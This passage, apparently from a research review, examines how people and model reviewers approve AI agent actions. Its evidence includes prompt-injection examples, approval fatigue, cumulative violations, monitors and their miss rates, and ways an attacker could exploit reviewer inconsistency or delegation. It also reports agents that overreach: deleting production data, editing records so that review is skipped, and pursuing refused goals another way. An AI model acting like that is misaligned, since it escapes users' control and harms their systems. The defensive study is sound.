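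None of these experiments put anything valuable at risk. Anthropic's testers had no reason to care about the files in a temporary environment, and some may have assumed that the organisers had made it safe. Approving a dangerous command there would be reasonable, or at least harmless. The same person might read more carefully before approving a command that affects a live customer database. The low human catch rate may therefore exaggerate how careless people are with their own systems.

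Time pressure probably made the game harder, since a typical run had about ten decisions in 60 seconds. The miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end, possibly because players got tired or rushed as the clock ran out. But players still caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, so time pressure can't explain the testers' much lower catch rate unless they were even more rushed.

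### Which tests resemble an attack through a tool response?

A test of whether the furniture shop's manager would catch the attacker's email needs a planted instruction, an agent that follows it, and an approval prompt that a person must answer before the action takes effect.

Anthropic's experiment tested only the approval prompt. The organisers changed what the tester saw, and no outside text influenced the agent. The danger was also clear from the command itself, whereas the manager's prompt might show an ordinary email with an unfamiliar address. People who approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands would presumably do no better with disguised ones in the same setting. But they might do better with their own data at stake, so the 13.6% catch rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit for the manager.

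Most of the game's threats were also visible in the command itself. The three project scripts are closer to a real hijack, because the player had to connect a harmless-looking request with text that had appeared earlier. The game showed the player that text, but the manager might have to open the ticket herself to see it, and in the Azure DevOps case the web page didn't display the planted instruction at all.

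HAT-Lab uses the most realistic route of attack. In five of its nine tasks, the agent read an instruction hidden in a document, a web page or code, and in a sixth, the instruction was in a tool's description. The email task is closest to the furniture shop, although Li and colleagues classify it as an attack on the agent's memory. In it, a stranger's message made the agent collect personal details from other emails, send them to the stranger and delete the evidence. When participants saw only a disclaimer, they noticed something wrong in 9.3% of these tasks.

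But nobody asked those participants to approve the email before the agent sent it. An approval prompt naming the recipient might have alerted more of them. In some other tasks, such as ranking job candidates, the attack changed only the agent's advice, so even a strict gate would have had no action to block. HAT-Lab therefore measures whether people notice an attack when there is no approval gate.

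Yan tested approval prompts, but the simulated agent overstepped without any planted instructions. The study by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to having all three elements, since attackers can plant text in tool responses and participants decide before the action runs. However, the participants were reviewing a set of prepared requests and had no work of their own to finish.

### What a field measurement would need

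The closest thing to evidence from real use is Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It covered sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. Among those in auto mode, 2.4% did.

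This comparison covers real work with real consequences, but to calculate a catch rate, Anthropic would also need to know how many harmful actions the agents proposed and how many of those the users refused. Auto mode was still optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have had different habits or projects from those who didn't. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may also have run under a standing allow rule, without anyone seeing a prompt.

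Companies already measure a similar skill by sending their staff fake phishing emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a long-term study in which employees received simulated attacks at random times and researchers tracked how employees reported them. A company could test approval gates in the same way by planting a harmless test instruction in a ticket or web page that an agent will read, letting the agent propose the action, and showing the user the normal approval prompt. The host would record the user's answer but block the action either way.

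Recording the answer is better than asking people about it later, as Li and colleagues did. In 13% of the reports about simulated emails in the phishing study, employees said they had opened the link or attachment when they hadn't. People can be wrong about their own behaviour soon afterwards, and an employee who has just failed a security test has another reason to misremember.

Some agents would ignore the planted instruction, so no approval prompt would appear. The company would have to count those cases separately, or it would credit users with stopping attacks that the model resisted. It could also insert a simulated harmful request directly, as Anthropic did, which would produce more user decisions but wouldn't reproduce the context of a hijack. It would also need to record when users refused harmless requests and when a standing rule allowed harmful actions without a prompt.

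The tests would have to be rare, since frequent ones would put people on alert and raise the catch rate. A company would need about 500 simulated attacks to estimate a catch rate of around 14% to within three percentage points. If one prompt in 1,000 were a test, that would take 500,000 prompts. Anthropic estimates that developers answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. At 100 a day, 250 developers would answer 500,000 in four working weeks. Each would face about two simulated attacks, though some would probably warn their colleagues after the first.

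## Why do people approve harmful actions, and do better prompts help?

People may approve a harmful action because they have stopped reading prompts, because the prompt doesn't show what the action will do, or because the action looks harmless to anyone who has forgotten an earlier step. A better prompt can supply missing information. In one 2026 experiment, better prompts raised the share of harmful actions that people caught from 45% to 76%. But the participants were only judging requests, and nobody has shown a gain of that size among people busy with their own work.

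### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many similar requests. It could explain why testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and why Claude Code users approve 97% of single actions but reject 39% of plans.

The ways people avoid the prompts are more informative than the approval rate. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off, and Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In June 2026, 5% of command-line users had a standing rule that allowed every shell command, and another 43% had one that allowed any program in a language such as Python.

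Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with its own reviewer, but independent researchers heard similar accounts from users. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all alike.

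Some people deliberately trade scrutiny for speed. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast agent. People in that position might approve even the first prompt of the day without reading it, before they are tired of prompts.

These are self-reports and probably flatter the respondents. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may also have attracted people with unusually strong views on the subject.

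The survey also found that about 77% of respondents check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 98.1% are more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. That makes sense for preventing accidents but is less suited to stopping a hijack, which may begin with a read. In the furniture shop, the agent first fetches the customer list through a tool the manager uses every day. She would have a better chance of noticing the email that follows, since 63.6% of respondents look harder at unexpected requests, but only if the prompt shows her what is unexpected about it.

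### Earlier evidence from phones and browsers

Research on this problem long predates AI agents. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed different versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Years of clicking through licence agreements seemed to have taught people to accept anything that looked like one. Polite wording, and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary, made users less likely to consent.

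When Felt, Ha and colleagues published *Android Permissions* in 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions just before installation. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, both in their internet survey of 308 users and in their laboratory study of 25. Attention alone would not have been enough, because only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

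People do heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings during normal browsing. Users clicked through between 9% and 23% of warnings about malicious software and phishing. When the browser couldn't verify a website's identity, they clicked through 33.0% of Firefox's warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's.

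Design probably explains some of the gap between the browsers. Firefox required three clicks to continue and remembered the decision by default, while Chrome required one click and showed the warning again on every visit. But the browsers also had different users, and Akhawe and Felt did not assign people to one or the other. They found signs that people paid less attention as warnings became more frequent, and that technically skilled users ignored warnings more often.

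A warning's accuracy may matter as much as its design. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, but badly configured websites caused many of the identity warnings. An agent's approval prompts are more like the identity warnings because almost every action that needs approval is harmless, and a person who learns this from experience isn't irrational.

Akhawe and Felt also reviewed older laboratory studies, including one that showed people a warning while they logged in to a bank. Overall, 53% of participants clicked through the warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. This supports the suspicion that experiments with nothing at stake, including those on AI agents, make people look more careless than they are.

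### Prompts that hide an action's effect

A person who reads every word of a prompt may still not know what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness not yet shown to cause harm. The researchers traced causes to the model in 168 reports, the host in 218 and the user's review in 105. Many reports had several causes.

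Of the 105 reports involving user review, 80 concerned users who had let actions run without approval, and 31 concerned prompts that told the user too little. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Prompts can also be too complicated to understand. When asked to replace one word in a file, Codex requested approval for a chain of commands that also checked for errors and verified the result. It then offered to stop asking about the editing command. Accepting would have allowed the same kind of change to other files without approval.

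Only 21 of the 290 reports involved prompt injection, so most of the harm was accidental. But the approval prompt is the same in either case, and an attacker can exploit whatever it leaves out. Zhong and colleagues' counts can't measure how often people refuse bad commands, because those who refuse one have little reason to report it.

Zhong and colleagues propose showing users the effects of commands instead of the commands. Their system, YoloFS, lets an agent work on files but holds back every change until the user accepts it. At the end, the user sees which files the agent created, changed or deleted. Reading a password can't be undone, so the system asks the user before the agent opens a file in a sensitive location, and the prompt names the file.

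On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user's input 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. It completed about as many tasks either way. The researchers also designed 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly did damage. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them. In the other three, it mistook the changes for normal behaviour and left them for the user to catch.

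Zhong and colleagues used a script that approved every request in place of a user, so they did not test whether a person would catch harmful actions. The method also can't help once an email has been sent.

### When every step looks permitted

Even an exact description of an action may omit what makes it harmful. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an external auditor. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

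The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file is forbidden only because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, in their terms, is one that a reviewer can recognise from the request alone, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient. The attacker's email in the furniture shop would be a local violation if the approval prompt showed the recipient and the customer list.

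The proposed remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction word for word, the file's history, and the exact action awaiting approval. A short statement just above the buttons connects them by explaining that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement doesn't call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction. She can also open the recorded events that support the statement.

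Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three other interfaces:

- The conventional prompt gives a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt adds the exact inputs of the tool call.
- The chronological log adds the user's original restriction and a complete list of events in time order.
- The ledger contains the same facts as the log but organises them around the consequence.

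Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each interface. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960.

| Interface | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Detailed prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
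| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 24.2% with the ledger. The log alone reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from giving people more information.

The benefit of reorganising the same facts is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, after adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger probably helped, but with 20 people per interface, the data are also compatible with no effect. They did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

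Participants decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, but still took twice as long as with the conventional prompt. They rated both information-rich screens as much more demanding than the conventional prompt.

The false-positive rate rose along with the catch rate, so some of the improvement may have come from people becoming more suspicious of everything. The threshold model introduced earlier can separate this from a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If $C$ is the catch rate, $F$ is the false-positive rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, then the reviewer's threshold $t$ and ability $d$ are

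$$t = -\Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad d = \Phi^{-1}(C) - \Phi^{-1}(F).$$

The threshold $t$ was 1.38 with the conventional prompt and 1.07 with the ledger, meaning that people refused more readily with the ledger. They were also better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as $d$ rose from 1.26 to 1.77. If only the threshold had changed, the catch rate would have risen from 45% to about 57%. Greater suspicion therefore accounts for roughly 12 of the 31 percentage points gained, and better judgement for most of the rest. This calculation is rough because it treats all the volunteers as one average reviewer.

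The ledger had no visible advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress a long chain too much, and a diagram or a step-by-step explanation might work better.

### Where the ledger gets its facts

The volunteers saw correct statements about each action's consequences. In normal use, a monitoring program would have to work these out, and it could be wrong. The monitor records the calls an agent makes and never relies on the agent's own account of them. It also tracks each file's ancestry. If the agent writes a file $z'$ from inputs $z_1, \dots, z_k$, the new file's recorded ancestry $\mathcal{L}(z')$ must include the ancestry of every input:

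$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i).$$

An agent therefore can't hide the origin of invoice rows by copying them through several files. But a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows, so the monitor can't decide the auditor's case by origin alone. It must also compare how the agent produced the file with what the user allowed. It classifies each action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if its records are incomplete.

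In a test on 120 unsafe actions, the monitor detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and classified six as unknown. It raised five false alerts on 120 harmless actions. It caught 86.2% of cumulative violations, but only 60.0% without information about file ancestry and 20.0% without any record of earlier steps. A reviewer who sees each action in isolation also lacks that record.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In 120 malicious runs per agent, it cut the number with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 for an agent running Llama 3.1 8B and from 58 to 7 for one running Qwen3 8B. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. These are small models, and the tests used prepared scenarios with complete records. When some records were missing, the monitor caught 63.8% of cumulative violations, and when every unknown action was blocked, the agents completed only 76.7% of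 harmless tasks. Attacks designed to evade the monitor lowered the share of cumulative violations it caught to 75.0%.

If the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer gets no statement about it, and a detailed screen with nothing alarming on it might reassure her more than a bare prompt would. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say researchers should next test whether people notice wrong or incomplete statements.

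An accurate display may also fail if the agent's explanation appears beside it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a simulated approver, a script that bases its decision on the agent's text whenever it can see any. An accurate approval card gave no protection until the researchers removed the agent's explanation. The script was designed to ignore the card in that case, so the result doesn't show how many people would do the same. But an approval screen loses little by leaving out the explanation, because a hijacked agent's reasons for an action don't help the person checking it.

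### Faster checking and false confidence

More detail doesn't help people who won't read it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Designers can summarise the reasoning, but a good summary may also lead people to believe that a bad result is sound.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, the agent listed every step it took. One task was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and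 only three of the six participants noticed.

The researchers then compared ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. However, the tasks differed between displays and may not have been equally difficult. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make a mistake such as misreading a price.

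For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the evidence. They compared this display with the original list of steps:

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

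The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much with 12 participants. People worked faster with the new display, but they were also more confident when they were wrong. The display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent classed as met, sometimes wrongly, and the researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

The ledger has no such ticks and leaves the verdict to the reviewer. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. This suggests that approval screens should present evidence without declaring an action safe, although the two experiments differed in many other ways. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants were also checking answers to research questions, not deciding whether to permit a harmful action.

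### Rules that users write in advance

Standing rules could reduce the number of prompts by letting people decide before the agent starts. In Yan's August 2026 study, however, people who wrote such rules blocked less overreach than people who answered a prompt for every action.

Yan analysed data from 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions were overreach, including reading the user's bank transactions and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

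Each participant used one of three permission designs. Under per-action approval, people decided on all 18 actions. Under automated review, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Under standing rules, people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

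| Permission design | Participants | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted | Average time spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned all the last recruits to the standing-rules group, which weakened the randomisation, but the original randomised sample showed a similar gap.

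The rules blocked little in advance because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote. The 35 people in this group faced 245 instances of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which made up about 90% of the overreach that went ahead.

A "never" rule for private information would have stopped all the overreach in that category without blocking anything necessary, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants didn't know which actions were coming, so keeping the decision open was reasonable. The other categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, which a single rule couldn't separate.

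Yan could not identify why people in this group approved more overreach when prompted. The popularity of "ask" doesn't explain it. People who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it, so those who did receive prompts may have been more permissive. That can explain at most part of the difference, because the group's overall blocking rate of 39.6% already includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Fatigue seems unlikely because this group answered fewer prompts than the per-action group. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already taken precautions. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs.

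People also changed their minds when a specific offer appeared. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants which actions the assistant should never take. In the standing-rules group, 56 of these unwanted actions later came up as prompts, and participants approved 24 of them. An attacker might benefit from the same tendency if a planted instruction produces a useful-looking request.

However, overreach is not always harmful. All 31 people in the per-action group who received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call, and most users would probably welcome it. Without that action, the group's catch rate rises from 59.6% to about 68%.

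More specific rules might work better. Yan suggests that software could detect when a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient and offer to allow that recipient in future, while still asking about new ones. In the furniture shop, such a rule would spare the manager prompts about regular customers but still show her the attacker's address. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, not a lasting preference, so software shouldn't treat them as permission. Asking the user to confirm the rule only partly solves this, because a tired user may approve that request too.

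Rules also depend on software that recognises which actions they cover. Yan used fixed categories in the study, but separately tested a model that sorted tools into categories by reading their descriptions. Under a "never" rule, its errors would have let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. The test didn't include deliberately misleading descriptions.

Even when a user refuses an action, the agent may pursue the same goal another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

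### How far design moves the catch rate

The ledger's 31-point gain over the conventional prompt is the largest improvement in these studies of agent approval. About three-quarters of it came from showing people more of the facts. However, the volunteers were attentive and expected to find unsafe requests. The closest comparison for people concentrating on other work is the HAT-Lab experiment, in which an interrupting alert raised the rate of noticing an attack from 8.6% to 25.0%, but those participants had no approval prompt to answer.

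The ledger's catch rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, where people refuse far fewer requests. Claude Code users refuse about 3%. If reviewers refused 3% of harmless requests but could tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as the volunteers could, the threshold model gives a catch rate of about 27% with the conventional prompt and 46% with the ledger. The ledger would still be worth having, but reviewers using it would miss more than half of the harmful actions.

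Even that estimate assumes people would spend as long on each request as the volunteers did. At the experiment's median times, someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 27 minutes on them with conventional prompts, or 55 minutes with the ledger. Many developers already turn prompts off to save less time than that, so a detailed screen is practical only if it appears rarely.

Showing fewer prompts doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Yan's study, automated review and standing rules each cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 10, but neither led people to block more overreach. A session of 18 actions may have been too short for fatigue to matter, so fewer prompts might help more over a full working day. No experiment has yet tested whether people doing their own work decide better when prompts are rare and show consequences in detail.

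## Can a model review the actions instead of a person?

A model can do better than a distracted person when the danger is visible in the action. In Anthropic's experiment, its model reviewer blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6%. Models do much worse when a request doesn't specify what the agent may change. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that, on such requests, Claude Code's reviewer allowed 54% of overreaching actions and OpenAI Codex's reviewer allowed 93%.

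### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode is the best documented automated reviewer. Anthropic describes two layers of defence, one for what the agent reads and one for what it does.

A probe scans each tool response before it enters the agent's context. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the text as suspect and return to the user's request. The agent still receives the full response, including the planted instruction, and may follow that instruction despite the warning.

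Claude Code then sorts the agent's proposed actions into three tiers:

- Reads and searches run without review, because they can't change anything. So do actions that match a user's narrow allow rules.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, and handing work to another agent.

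The reviewer is a general-purpose model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026) with long written instructions. It first gives a one-word verdict, and is told to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to allow, the action runs. If the verdict is to block, the model rereads the same material and reasons about it before making a final decision. Most actions pass the quick check, so Anthropic runs the slower one only on the rest.

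The instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, and some exceptions. The reviewer must judge an action by what it would do, even if it looks harmless. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to consider the script's contents. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, asking the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a software project) does not authorise it to delete them in bulk from a shared server.

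After a block, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer approach without working around the refusal. After repeated blocks, control returns to a person, or the session ends if the agent is running where nobody can answer.

### Why the reviewer doesn't read tool responses

Claude Code gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes all tool responses and everything the agent wrote to explain itself.

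In the furniture shop, the reviewer would read the manager's request for a summary, the query for the tickets, the query for the customer list, and the proposed email to an unfamiliar address. It would never read the attacker's ticket, and wouldn't need to, because the manager's request doesn't require sending the customer list to anyone.

If a reviewer reads the tool responses along with the user's messages and the agent's calls, an attacker who controls part of a response can address the reviewer directly. Auto mode's reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's calls, so the attacker's text can affect its decision only by changing those calls. The attacker has to get the agent to propose a call that does harm and also looks like something the user wanted.

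This doesn't completely shut out the attacker. A hijacked agent can copy the attacker's words into the inputs of a call, such as the body of an email, and the reviewer has to read those inputs to judge the call. The attacker can also exploit delegation. When one agent gives work to a second, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a hijacked agent's orders would look fully authorised. Claude Code therefore reviews the handoff and checks the second agent's whole history when it reports back. If that final check finds a problem, Claude Code only adds a warning.

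Hiding tool responses also deprives the reviewer of evidence. If the agent proposes to cancel a computing job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this drawback partly because, in its own tests, adding the tool responses and the agent's messages made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

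Yang and colleagues measured the effect of hiding tool responses more directly. They had nine models judge 227 recorded actions through a copy of the review procedure in Qwen Code, a coding agent that hides tool responses in the same way. With the users' original, vague requests, adding tool responses didn't help, and the miss rate went from 58% to 62%. When the requests stated exactly what the agent could change, adding tool responses cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. For cancelled jobs, where the command often contains only a number, it fell from 60% to 4%.

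A reviewer does a good deal worse when it can't read tool responses, but only if it knows the rules that the evidence in them bears on. Yang and colleagues did not plant any text aimed at the reviewer, so their experiment measures how much hiding responses harms the review, but not how much it protects the reviewer from such text.

Anthropic has since taken a middle course, in which Claude Code gives the reviewer selected facts without the rest of the text the agent has read. Before the agent uploads code, Claude Code supplies whether the destination is public or private. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, it supplies what work is at risk.

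### How accurate auto mode is

Anthropic published results for each stage of the review in March 2026.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage has flagged. For every 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage flags 850 and the second releases all but 40. But it also releases some harmful ones. The first stage missed 18 of the 1,000 synthetic leaks, and the second released another 39. Since Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages vote against it, the overall catch rate is the product of the two:

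$$0.982 \times 0.960 \approx 0.943.$$

The 17% miss rate on real overreach, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is about nine actions out of 52. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which was probably harder to spot.

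The synthetic leaks are closer to what a hijacked agent would do, and many were disguised. The reviewer did better on them, perhaps because almost no request would justify sending secrets to an outside address.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

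It later added a category of "hard denies", actions that auto mode should never approve, regardless of what the user seems to have said. These include sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This removes one way for the reviewer to misread consent, but the reviewer still has to recognise the action as a leak.

Anthropic also ran a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, and Apollo tested it again with a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received. Across the shared and withheld attacks together, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

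The shared attacks could flatter that figure, since Anthropic had studied them. On the withheld set, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, while missing about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had started from a 12% miss rate there too, it would have ended at

$$0.12 \times 0.5 + 0.88 \times 0.02 \approx 0.078,$$

or about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the strengthened reviewer, however, so part of the gain may come from blocking more of everything.

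The evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among the sessions Anthropic flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%), and auto mode also did better at every other severity level. But Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so these percentages don't show which mode had less harm across all sessions.

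Suppose, for example, that there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto-mode sessions. The published percentages would then correspond to about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would be no safer. Agents in auto mode run for longer without interruption, which could well lead to more flags. If the safety systems instead flagged fewer auto-mode sessions than manual ones, the published comparison would understate auto mode's advantage.

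### Requests that leave the limits unstated

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. For example, a user might ask the agent to deal with "the stale jobs" in a certain range, where some of the jobs belong to colleagues. For each request, the researchers listed the items the agent was allowed to change.

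In April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, these requests led to 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond the permitted items, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

The reviewer never received 36.8% of the 253 actions because they were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code exempts from review. The benchmark kept its records of jobs and stored objects in such files, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the records directly. Reviewing an edit afterwards helps little if it has already changed a live system. The exemption still applied in the later version of Claude Code described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026).

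Of the 160 actions that did reach it, the reviewer blocked 29.7% of the overreaching ones and 31.9% of the permitted ones, so its decisions on them were no better than chance. It seemed to respond more to how risky an action looked than to whether the user had allowed it. When a request concerned live systems instead of test systems, auto mode's overall miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

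Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected examples of overreach from its employees' work, while AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden items side by side. Another model judged which actions were overreach, and a person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44.

In autumn 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The model reviewers missed 13 of 24 overreaching actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. Of the 143 overreaching actions, 132 broke a rule that did not appear in the request or any earlier tool response, such as a rule that the user could delete only her own files.

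A stranger reading the same request could not have known those rules either. Ji and colleagues say the permitted items follow mechanically from each request, but this later analysis suggests that most of the limits appeared only in the answer key. The high miss rates therefore reflect the vagueness of the requests as much as the reviewers' judgement.

When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, all three reviewers improved.

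| Reviewer | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False-positive rate, original request | False-positive rate, limits stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% differs from the 54% in the live runs because the reviewer's verdict on the same action can vary. Over three rounds, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. An attacker whose first attempt fails might therefore succeed by repeating it.

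Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. In 384 new runs that included the limits, no agent proposed an overreaching action. But the list of limits was complete and came from the benchmark's own answers. Real users would omit some limits, and nobody has tested how well a partial list works.

The study also included 244 cases with planted instructions, but all the overreach came from ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how often these reviewers would catch a hijacked agent. The reviewers also blocked some legitimate actions in those cases, about 12% for Claude Code's reviewer and 0.7% for Codex's.

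### Codex Auto-review

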